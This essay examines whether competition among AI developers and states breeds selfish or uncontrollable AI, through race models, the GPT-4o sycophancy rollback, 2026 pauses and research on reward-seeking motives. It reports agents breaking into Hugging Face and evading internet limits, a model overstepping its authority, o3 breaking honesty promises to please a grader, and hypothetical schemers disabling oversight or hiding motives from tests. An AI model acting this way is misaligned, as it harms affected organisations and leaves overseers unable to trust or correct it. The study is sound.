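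Security fears also make losing worse. In the two-developer example, a developer that loses to a safe rival gets nothing, but a state might fear that the winner will dominate it. Suppose each side's payoff is −200 in a disaster and −*L* if it loses to a rival whose AI is safe. Against a careful rival, a state's expected payoff is 50 − 0.5*L* if it is careful too and 36 − 0.1*L* if it speeds up, so speeding up is better once *L* exceeds 35. A pause in which nobody builds the AI would avoid this, because nobody could lose to a rival.

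Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to maximise safety. They find four possible patterns:

- If catastrophe costs little compared with losing, both states race.
- If it costs more, both prefer a mutual pause but race if they expect the other to.
- If it costs enough, both pause whatever the other does.
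- If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

A pause is easier to sustain when winning the race brings a smaller advantage. Hinton's hope that states will coordinate against a takeover fits the second pattern, in which states need to trust each other.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, much more bleakly, that states will race however large the catastrophe is. It assumes that the winner takes everything and that both sides suffer equally from a catastrophe. In the two-developer example, if a fast developer always beat a careful one, being careful against a fast rival would not reduce the chance of disaster, so it would not be worthwhile however large the loss. But mutual care would still be stable if each side stood to lose more than 150 in a disaster and trusted the other to be careful. The paper's conclusion therefore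 seems too strong where states can check on each other.

Military competition adds pressure to hand decisions to machines. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that automated warfare could let an accident escalate before people could intervene.

### From hasty developers to selfish AI

In these models, AI is only a prize that may come with a disaster. A hasty developer might release a system that is clumsy or easy to hack but not selfish. The argument that careless developers lead to selfish AI needs further steps, some more convincing than others.

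Less testing lets more faults of every kind through, so it makes AI less reliable without making it more selfish in particular. But developers also use tests to decide which systems to keep. In the earlier example of selection for capability and controllability, controllability rose under an accurate test and fell under a cruder one. A race that led developers to rely on cruder tests could therefore cause selection to lower controllability instead of raising it.

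Weaker constraints have a more direct effect on selfish behaviour. A developer in a hurry will want to drop the rules that hinder it most, which are likely to include those that stop an agent from profiting at other people's expense. Hendrycks expects agents with looser rules to win this way. Rules that hinder nobody, or that customers insist on, should survive even a fierce race.

Delegation removes people from decisions, as in Hendrycks's story of the advertising company. If an AI agent also decides which other AI systems to buy, it takes over some of the selection that people would otherwise do. It might choose systems that are good for the company, but it might also favour ones that cooperate well with AI and ignore people's interests.

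AI-designed successors would take over more of that job. In Harris's model, deception spreads if it gets a system more computing power, and a race makes this more likely because evaluators have less time to examine each design. AI systems that write training data for their successors could also pass on traits that nobody has noticed.

Developers can undo the first two changes fairly easily, by testing for longer or restoring a rule. Delegation is harder to reverse because people may lose the skills and staff needed to take the work back. All four changes can make selfish behaviour more common even if no AI system wants to survive or gain power.

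### Institutions that stop needing people

A race might also harm people through institutions whose AI systems mostly follow orders. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is responsible. In one, companies let AI manage them, and those closest to full automation make deals faster than the rest. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities trade more and more with each other, until this "production web" can run without input from outside companies.

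The companies' boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or appeasing them. By the time everyone sees the danger, people depend on the companies' facilities and cannot shut them down. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch argues that AI systems could destroy the air their own shareholders breathe even while obeying them. A company could automate everything, produce as much as its rivals, and still spend the proceeds on people. But Critch argues that boards would tell their AI systems to stop consulting them, because consultation is slow, and that each board would do this while wishing the others would stop. The AI systems would obey but make trade-offs that the boards would have rejected. Small departures from what people want could also add up over millions of decisions.

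This explains how boards could lose oversight better than it explains why companies would abandon people altogether. Looking after people might slow a rich company only slightly. If two companies start at the same size, and one grows by 20% a year while the other grows by 19% because it spends more on people, the first will be only about 9% larger after ten years. That would leave time to agree on a remedy, though much less if automated companies grew many times faster than companies do now.

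Kulveit and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy and the state without hostile AI or a sudden leap in AI ability. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need them as workers and customers. If AI systems filled most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to look after people, and people would have less power to object. An institution that kept serving people even when this put it at a disadvantage might lose to one that didn't.

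Oil-rich states are a partial comparison, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. Some of them repress their citizens, but Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, remained one. So institutions that need people less do not always abandon them, and the rights people hold beforehand may matter a great deal. Unlike a fully automated state, however, Norway's government still needs people to run the country.

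*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI advances without interruption while people lose their power. Those losses might themselves interrupt AI's progress. As jobs disappear, people can vote for restrictions, strike where they still have work, and stop buying what automated companies sell. These responses are strongest early on, while institutions still need people, and would work less well against a company that sells mainly to machines.

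## What have companies and governments done under competition?

People who know the AI industry well disagree about the effects of competition between companies. In a talk that Lichtenberg reported in June 2026, Hinton compared AI companies to warring bands of chimps and expected their race to make AI unkind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom. But he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that companies can also push each other to be more careful, and he compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

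Hinton is talking about the traits of AI systems and Amodei about the habits of companies, so both could be right. Most of what companies have disclosed is about their own habits. The best-documented case of users' approval changing an AI system's character is GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in May 2024.

### How approval made a chatbot worse

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

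OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model answers a prompt, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

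Changes that are harmless on their own can cause a problem together. In an invented example, the main signal gives a frank answer 7 points and a flattering one 5, while user approval gives them 5 and 9. If approval makes up 20% of the total score, the frank answer scores higher, by 6.6 to 5.8. If a second change of the same size raises that share to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 6.6 to 6.2. The flattering answer overtakes the frank one when approval's share passes one third, so a developer who tested each change separately would see no problem.

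OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not catch the model's sycophancy. None of them specifically measured it, although staff had discussed the risk. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users had liked it.

The users' reaction was poor evidence because user approval had also become part of the reward, so measuring it couldn't reveal problems that the reward missed. The trial may also have been too short, since someone may enjoy being told to quit her job and regret it a month later. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

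The episode is strong evidence that a developer can unintentionally select for a harmful trait. It is weaker evidence about the effects of competition, because OpenAI didn't mention rivals in its account, and a company without rivals might also try to please its users. Competition presumably adds to the temptation to please them, since unhappy users can switch to a rival.

OpenAI also withdrew the update within days. It promised to block future launches over problems such as deception or unreliability even when user tests look good, and said it was adding tests for sycophancy. But flattery is easy to notice when a popular chatbot flatters everyone at once, so a subtler fault would probably have lasted longer.

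### The model that users wanted back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they felt they had lost a companion, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite further protests. OpenAI said in its announcement that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day.

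Users' attachment to GPT-4o gave it a survival advantage by helping to keep it in ChatGPT for about six months after OpenAI first removed it. This probably counts as selfish by Hendrycks's broad definition, but it is worrying only if the users were worse off, which is hard to establish. Some may have relied on GPT-4o too much, while others just liked its style. They were also not defending the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier.

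Users' attachment to an old model keeps it available only while enough of them would cancel without it. Suppose the model costs $2 million a month to keep available, and its admirers pay $20 a month each. Keeping it is worthwhile if more than 100,000 of them would otherwise cancel. A small group of devoted users can therefore save a model that most people have forgotten.

GPT-4o's warm style outlasted the model. OpenAI said that feedback from people who preferred this warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Since imitation counts towards fitness, users' attachment may have done more to preserve the style than to preserve GPT-4o itself. Attachment could have this effect without GPT-4o wanting anything.

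### Promises that depend on rivals

Competition has also affected the rules that companies set for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the safeguards it requires for models that could cause severe harm. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it might adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

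The clause makes some sense because one company's caution protects people less once another has released something equally dangerous. But it also lets the least careful company lower everyone else's standards. The promise to stay more protective limits this effect, since companies that all kept it could not keep lowering their standards in response to each other. However, a single company that made no such promise could keep lowering its standards, and the others could follow while staying slightly more protective.

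Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is clear evidence that rivalry weakens safety, because a company known for caution loosened its rule and made the new one depend on its lead over competitors.

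A developer can drop a promise without behaving worse, however. Anthropic voluntarily delayed the training of its next model nine months after the newsletter Transformer covered the change in an article titled *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). But even if conduct stays the same, losing a believable promise can matter in a race where each developer is willing to be careful only if it expects the others to be. Such a promise makes it safer for everyone to be careful, and removing it makes everyone more suspicious.

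By June, Anthropic was calling for a mechanism through which leading developers and governments could slow or pause AI development together, according to Quartz (2026). The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, since at least one rival would always refuse. That may be too cynical, but a company commits itself to very little when it agrees to slow down only if everyone else does.

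### The pauses of 2026

Between August and November 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic held back work that would have helped them compete.

| When | Company | What it held back | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for about two weeks | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and some riskier training, for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
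| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent had got around limits on its internet access |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably stayed within its authority in tests |
| November | Anthropic | Training of its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

Three of these decisions followed an incident, and a fourth followed poor test results. This supports Boudry and Friederich's view that developers act against bad behaviour when they see it. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1, which Reuters covered in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), is almost a textbook case of domestication, because it stopped a model that had overstepped its authority from spreading. But the methods used to build that model may survive in GPT-6.2,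 which OpenAI has since released. Outsiders can't tell how much the two models share.

The companies mostly waited for something to go wrong, which is less reassuring. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explains why that is risky. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face intrusion, and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. If the first serious incident were that bad, a pause afterwards would come too late.

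Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic decided in November to postpone *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. But he had written in September that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of two things that convinced him to slow down, so incidents probably influenced the decision.

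According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to working on safety, security and monitoring, and over 100 more employees are to follow. The company has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. If the reassigned staff stay in their new roles, their move may matter more than the six-week delay, since Anthropic can make up the lost time later.

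### Agreeing to slow down

Some of the pressure for a slowdown came from inside the companies. By late July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They said that industry, government and society might need a way to buy time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece 2026). Their main request was for the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing so (quoted in AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). They were asking for the ability to slow AI down, which is easier to agree on than an actual slowdown.

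On 12 September, Amodei asked for an actual slowdown, citing the intrusion and the speed at which AI had begun to help build its successors. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that even an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

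Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised that day that OpenAI would do the same, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed support.

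Altman's promise shows that companies can copy their rivals' caution as well as their carelessness. But a company can let evaluators in without slowing down, and slowing down would be a much bigger sacrifice.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was less convinced. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models. The delay suggests that companies don't always sacrifice safety to keep up. But a company that can delay one product for a while may still be unable to slow down for a year while others carry on.

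Critics also question Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a handful of unregulated companies racing for customers and investors is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but he notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that regulation would mainly burden new companies. It adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

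A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would preserve Anthropic's lead, so Anthropic gives up little by supporting one. Musk's support is harder to explain this way. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks that the other companies will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and a slowdown could make that even harder. But Musk gave up nothing by saying that he agreed.

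On 30 November, hours after Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. These limits could rise as safety improves. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complained that it must make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. In response, it will publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although this information is commercially sensitive.

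OpenAI also said that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. This supports Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's fear that selecting for ability makes AI harder to control, at least if models that are harder to monitor are also harder to control. OpenAI has an interest in looking responsible, but it also has better access to the models than almost anyone else.

### What caution cost

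Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and about 12% to 23% of the lead over China. Anthropic will probably lose less than six weeks, because it has continued its smaller research projects, and Amodei expects these to make up for part of the delay.

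As Tech Trenches points out, outsiders also can't verify the dates. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. The delay itself is probably real, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the documents for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But Anthropic still released new products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, so it seems to have postponed future income more than current income.

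An earlier decision by Anthropic may have involved a greater sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. This happened before the summer's incidents, and in the same year that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. So a company can loosen its promises and still give up a significant competitive advantage for safety.

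Rivals did not stop when Anthropic and OpenAI did. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new models in Google's Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, even though Hassabis had backed a slower pace. But Google must have begun work on at least some of them before Amodei's first essay. The releases show that Hassabis's verbal support did not immediately slow Google down, but they don't show that Google sped up to take advantage of others slowing down.

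OpenAI said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and almost a fifth below plan. The article attributes this mainly to a lukewarm reception for GPT-6.2. The pause may have contributed by leaving less time to improve the model, but there is no direct evidence of this.

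Customers could leave a cautious developer even before it falls behind. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' promises to slow down unsettled some startups that rely on their models. A business that has built its product on one company's AI has reason to worry that a competitor's supplier might improve faster. If many customers switched for that reason, they would favour the less careful developer even if they had no objection to safety.

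Investors have not clearly punished caution so far. Anthropic's share sale in November was the largest in history, and its shares rose by about 7% on the day the delay made headlines. The rise isn't good evidence that investors like delays, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

Caution can also bring advantages, and Amodei's *race to the top* relies on this. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, the other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. If responsible practices attract scarce researchers, they may on balance put a company at only a slight disadvantage, or even give it an advantage.

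The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own account. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the dynamic cool but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want a job at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about the practice's importance. He also objects that Anthropic's success encourages other companies to build powerful AI faster as well as more carefully. Amodei accepts that a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices but also speeds up the field. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

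### What governments have done

American leaders have mostly treated AI as a contest they must win. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's first essay, and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. Later in September, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

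Roussel and colleagues' model implies that a president who believes the winner takes everything will find it hard to justify slowing down. Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In response, The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

Trump nevertheless accepted some oversight. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Amodei welcomed the accord as a step in the same direction as his own proposal. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company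 that fell behind could ignore it.

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States also announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. This fits Hinton's hope that states will cooperate against an AI takeover, but reporting incidents requires far less trust than jointly slowing AI development. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei's essay gave the newspaper some grounds for suspicion, because he wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping American restrictions on chip exports.

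Congress may go further than Trump. Lotz reported at the end of November that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. American states have so far led on AI regulation, and some politicians want a federal law that would override state laws. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

The European Union's AI Act already sets binding rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

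The law applies to every company that offers such models in Europe, wherever it is based, so all competitors there face the same requirements. A careful company therefore loses less to a careless one than it would under a voluntary agreement. But the Commission has less power over models that a company keeps for its own research, which are the ones most likely to help design the next generation.

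## Does competition select an AI's values or only its competence?

Customers, evaluators and regulators respond to what an AI system does, and very different goals can lead to the same actions. An AI that wants people to flourish for a million years and one that wants to make as many paper clips as possible both need to survive and gather resources first, as instrumental convergence implies. If both are patient, they may compete in the same way and act differently only after they have won. Competition would then select for patience and skill, but not for particular goals.

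This is probably the best reason to doubt that competition will give AI selfish goals. But AI might still behave badly in the meantime, because an AI with kind goals would compete as hard as its rivals.

### Saving kindness for later

The researcher Carl Shulman made this argument in 2012 with an example about colonising space. Two neighbouring civilisations set out at the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. The Locusts devote no resources to happiness, but this gives them little advantage, because the Eudaimonians can also spread at almost full speed and create happy lives only after they have reached the last galaxies within range.

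The Eudaimonians' only handicap is that their probes have to carry instructions for what to do at the end. Each probe already needs an advanced AI and a huge store of technical information, so Shulman guesses that the extra instructions might slow it down by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends long before a handicap of a trillionth matters, though even that would be decisive in an endless race. The Locusts might also burn whole solar systems to go slightly faster. The Eudaimonians could do the same as long as it gained them more than it used up, and stop as the unclaimed galaxies ran out.

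The plan works only if the probes keep a goal for billions of years without acting on it. Shulman thinks computers can do this far better than living things, because they can compare spare copies of their data and correct errors. His argument is convincing for a file that a machine copies exactly, but less so for today's AI lineages, whose developers retrain or redesign each generation.

### Copying a rival's strategy

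Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applied similar reasoning to people competing with AI. The name comes from an argument about games like noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player in such a game can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, and they can't both win.

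Christiano assumes that for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use a comparable one to gain about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later what to do with it. If the assumption is true, people whose AI systems control 60% of all resources should end up with roughly 60% of the influence.

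Christiano offers this as a premise for other arguments and describes several ways it could fail. Some people care little about the distant future and will spend their resources now, which he expects to give AI systems with long-term goals a one-time advantage rather than a growing one. He also worries that people will hand their resources to a badly designed AI because they mistakenly think it is a good idea.

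The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a more basic objection in the comments. He argued that an AI that defers to its user will repeat the user's mistakes, and that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano replied that the AI would defer to broad wishes, such as making money and leaving the user in control of it, and would not need instructions about which company to start. Dai thought this conflated narrow wishes, which make an AI safe to use, with broad ones, which allow it to compete.

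Dai seems right that there is a trade-off. The broader the instruction, the less the user can check how the AI carries it out. Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, so supervision has a downside for safety even when the AI shares its user's goals.

### The price of caring now

People alive today can't wait until AI has finished competing. An AI that cares about them has to spend something on them now, and even a small expense can add up. Suppose two AI lineages start with equal resources and invest them equally well, but one of them spends 1% of its resources on people every year. After *t* years, it has 0.99^t times as much as its rival, so its share of the total is

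share = 0.99^t / (1 + 0.99^t)

The share falls from 50% to about 27% after 100 years and to under 1% after 500. The growth rate doesn't affect the share because it multiplies both lineages' resources equally.

But a shrinking share doesn't have to mean less help. If investments grow by 5% a year, the caring lineage has about 48 times its original resources after a century and spends 48 times as much on people. The danger is that the rival, which by then has about 131 times its original resources, could use those resources against people or the lineage that looks after them.

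Several things could stop the decline, as the table shows.

| What changes | Caring lineage's share after 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 0.7% |
| Growth ends after 50 years, and each lineage keeps what it has | 38% | 38% |
| Care costs the same amount every year, and investments grow by 5% | 44% | 44% |
| People repay the full cost of their care | 50% | 50% |
| The lineage postpones all care | 50% | 50% |

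A limit to growth helps the caring lineage only if its property is secure. Once nobody can claim anything new, a lineage can grow only by taking what others own. If an attacker needs ten times the defender's resources, the caring lineage can hold out until it has less than a tenth of what its rival has. That happens after about 229 years if nothing else stops its share from falling, so an advantage in defence can delay the loss for a long time but can't prevent it alone.

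The fixed cost may be the most realistic case. The original example assumes that spending on people grows as fast as the lineage does, but keeping a given number of people healthy and comfortable doesn't become more expensive as AI gets richer. If the lineage spends 1% of its *starting* resources every year, the long-run effect is the same as losing 21% of its resources at the outset, which is a serious setback but doesn't keep growing. People would be secure under this arrangement but wouldn't share in most of the new wealth.

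Repayment by people works if it covers what the lineage spends on them, much as in Lo and Zhao's condition for rewards. The payments also have to grow with the lineage. If the lineage grows by 5% a year and the payments stay the same, payments that cover the full cost at first will cover only about half after 14 years.

Postponing all care preserves the lineage's share but does nothing for anyone who needs help in the meantime. A better compromise would be to keep people safe now, which takes relatively few resources, and postpone the kinds of generosity that take more.

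### Which costs can't wait?

In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (Carlsmith, 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AI at almost anything, but that human values might still compete. Parents who hire a security guard don't have to be good at guarding, because the guard protects what they care about. AI systems could similarly compete on behalf of people.

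Getting AI systems to adopt good goals may be difficult and expensive. Carlsmith separates that expense from the disadvantages an AI faces from having good goals, even once it has fully adopted them. Better engineering could remove the first problem, but it would not help an AI that loses to competitors because it refuses to steal.

He also separates these disadvantages from wasteful races, such as arms races, which everyone has a reason to stop. Even an AI that wanted only paper clips would agree not to burn a galaxy for a little extra speed, since it could make the galaxy into paper clips. But a system that wants to consume resources as fast as possible, like Shulman's Locusts, would not agree, because it does not object to the waste.

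Carlsmith lists other ways in which good goals might lose:

- Moral rules may forbid a winning strategy, or the strategy may cause suffering that only a good agent minds.
- Human bodies are frail, so an agent that protects people has a weakness its rivals lack.
- Keeping successors faithful to the original goals takes effort.
- Bad values may be easier to spread by persuasion.
- Careful agents may lose to those that act without thinking.

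Shulman's solution doesn't work for most of these. An AI can postpone making people happy until after the competition, but a rule against lying applies during it. So Hendrycks's argument about weak constraints still holds. The disadvantages that matter most are those that an AI bears while it is still competing, that its rivals don't share, and that nobody compensates it for.

Carlsmith admits that the Locusts are a convenient example, because he could choose the rival that would be hardest for agents with good values to beat. Real competition may never produce a system whose only goal is to spread. But he thinks competition could gradually push systems in that direction, since an agent that comes to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage over one that values it only as a means.

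A commenter on the talk was less worried. They put the chance that defence in space will take few resources at perhaps 80%, because an attacker has to send its forces a very long way while a defender is already there. They therefore expected Locust-like systems to destroy only about 20% of the future's value if nobody restrained them, though they accepted that very large structures in space might be easy targets. On Earth, however, distance gives little protection to AI lineages that share power grids and data centres, so protecting their property would depend much more on courts and police.

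### The same conduct from different motives

The competing systems discussed so far have fixed goals. But developers also shape an AI system's goals when they train it, and training, like a market, acts on behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris's *behavioral selection model* (2025) is a way to predict which motives will result, by considering which patterns of thought lead an AI to act in ways that cause training to preserve those patterns.

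*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the proposal, describes three kinds of AI that training might produce. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or influence over how the finished system behaves, as an end in itself. A schemer wants that influence as a means to some long-term goal. A kludge has a collection of narrower drives that happened to score well, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes only the known tests. In the idealised model, all three behave identically during training.

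Systems with different motives could behave very differently later. A system that cheats on tests out of a collection of learned habits probably won't invent a new way to seize power. A capable system that wants reward might, if it saw an opportunity, and a schemer might disable its oversight or tamper with the goals of its successors. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, apparently to understand how a scorer worked, could have had any of these motives.

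A system that wants to do the task its developers intended can also look the same, provided that the grader (the automated process that scores its answers) rewards exactly that. Where the grader makes mistakes, selection starts to favour one motive over the other. If the grader scores 2% of tasks wrongly, a system that wants the task done loses those points, while a system that wants reward collects them. If training favoured each motive in proportion to its score, the odds in favour of reward-seeking would grow about 7.5-fold over 100 rounds. Real training adjusts a single model instead of choosing among many, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how a small disadvantage to honesty could add up within training too.

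Developers can reduce the conflict through inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed, so it can score well without disobeying anyone. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports experiments in which learning to exploit a grader made a model behave worse in other situations, and inoculation prompting reduced the effect.

### Telling the motives apart

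Researchers can test whether a model pursues its task or its reward by changing what it believes about the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and taught the other the reverse. Each copy then received a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

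Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the model's choices came to depend much more on what it thought the grader rewarded, even when its developers wanted the opposite.

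The researchers changed the model's beliefs through training because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in its instructions or recognise it as a test. In one selected example, GPT-5.5 treated such a claim as a test and wrote code the way the user preferred. In similar training on a different model, gpt-oss-120b, teaching it to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

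This is good evidence that selecting for behaviour can affect something like motive. But the o3 results come from one training run, and the trend varied between tasks. These versions also had no safety training, so they may differ from the models people use. And the method can't show whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or only to avoid being changed.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests a way to investigate the second question. In an *honest test*, developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training in an isolated environment, where it can give itself the maximum reward. The AI knows that if it accepts, the developers will probably not deploy it as it is. A system that wants immediate reward should accept, while one that wants influence should refuse in order to stay in use.

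In principle, the two tests together could identify all three motives:

| What the system wants | If it learns that the grader rewards something other than the task | If it can have maximum reward but will then lose its job |
|---|---|---|
| The task done | Does the task | Refuses |
| Reward | Follows the grader | Accepts |
| Influence | Follows the grader, if scores decide which systems stay in use | Refuses |

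The results could mislead. A system that wants influence might realise that researchers are looking for signs of grader-following, do the task properly, and look like a system that cares about the task. A system that wants reward might refuse the offer because it doesn't believe the developers. Redwood Research also expects most systems to have mixed motives. The most informative test would be to see what an AI does once nobody can remove it, but developers are trying to avoid that situation.

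A laboratory that discovers its best model is a reward-seeker can deploy it anyway, train it until the warning signs disappear, or take the time to find a real solution and perhaps fall behind its competitors. Redwood Research worries that training away the signs could leave a model that seeks influence and therefore hides its motives better. Competition between companies could thus affect AI systems' motives even though no company is choosing systems for their motives.

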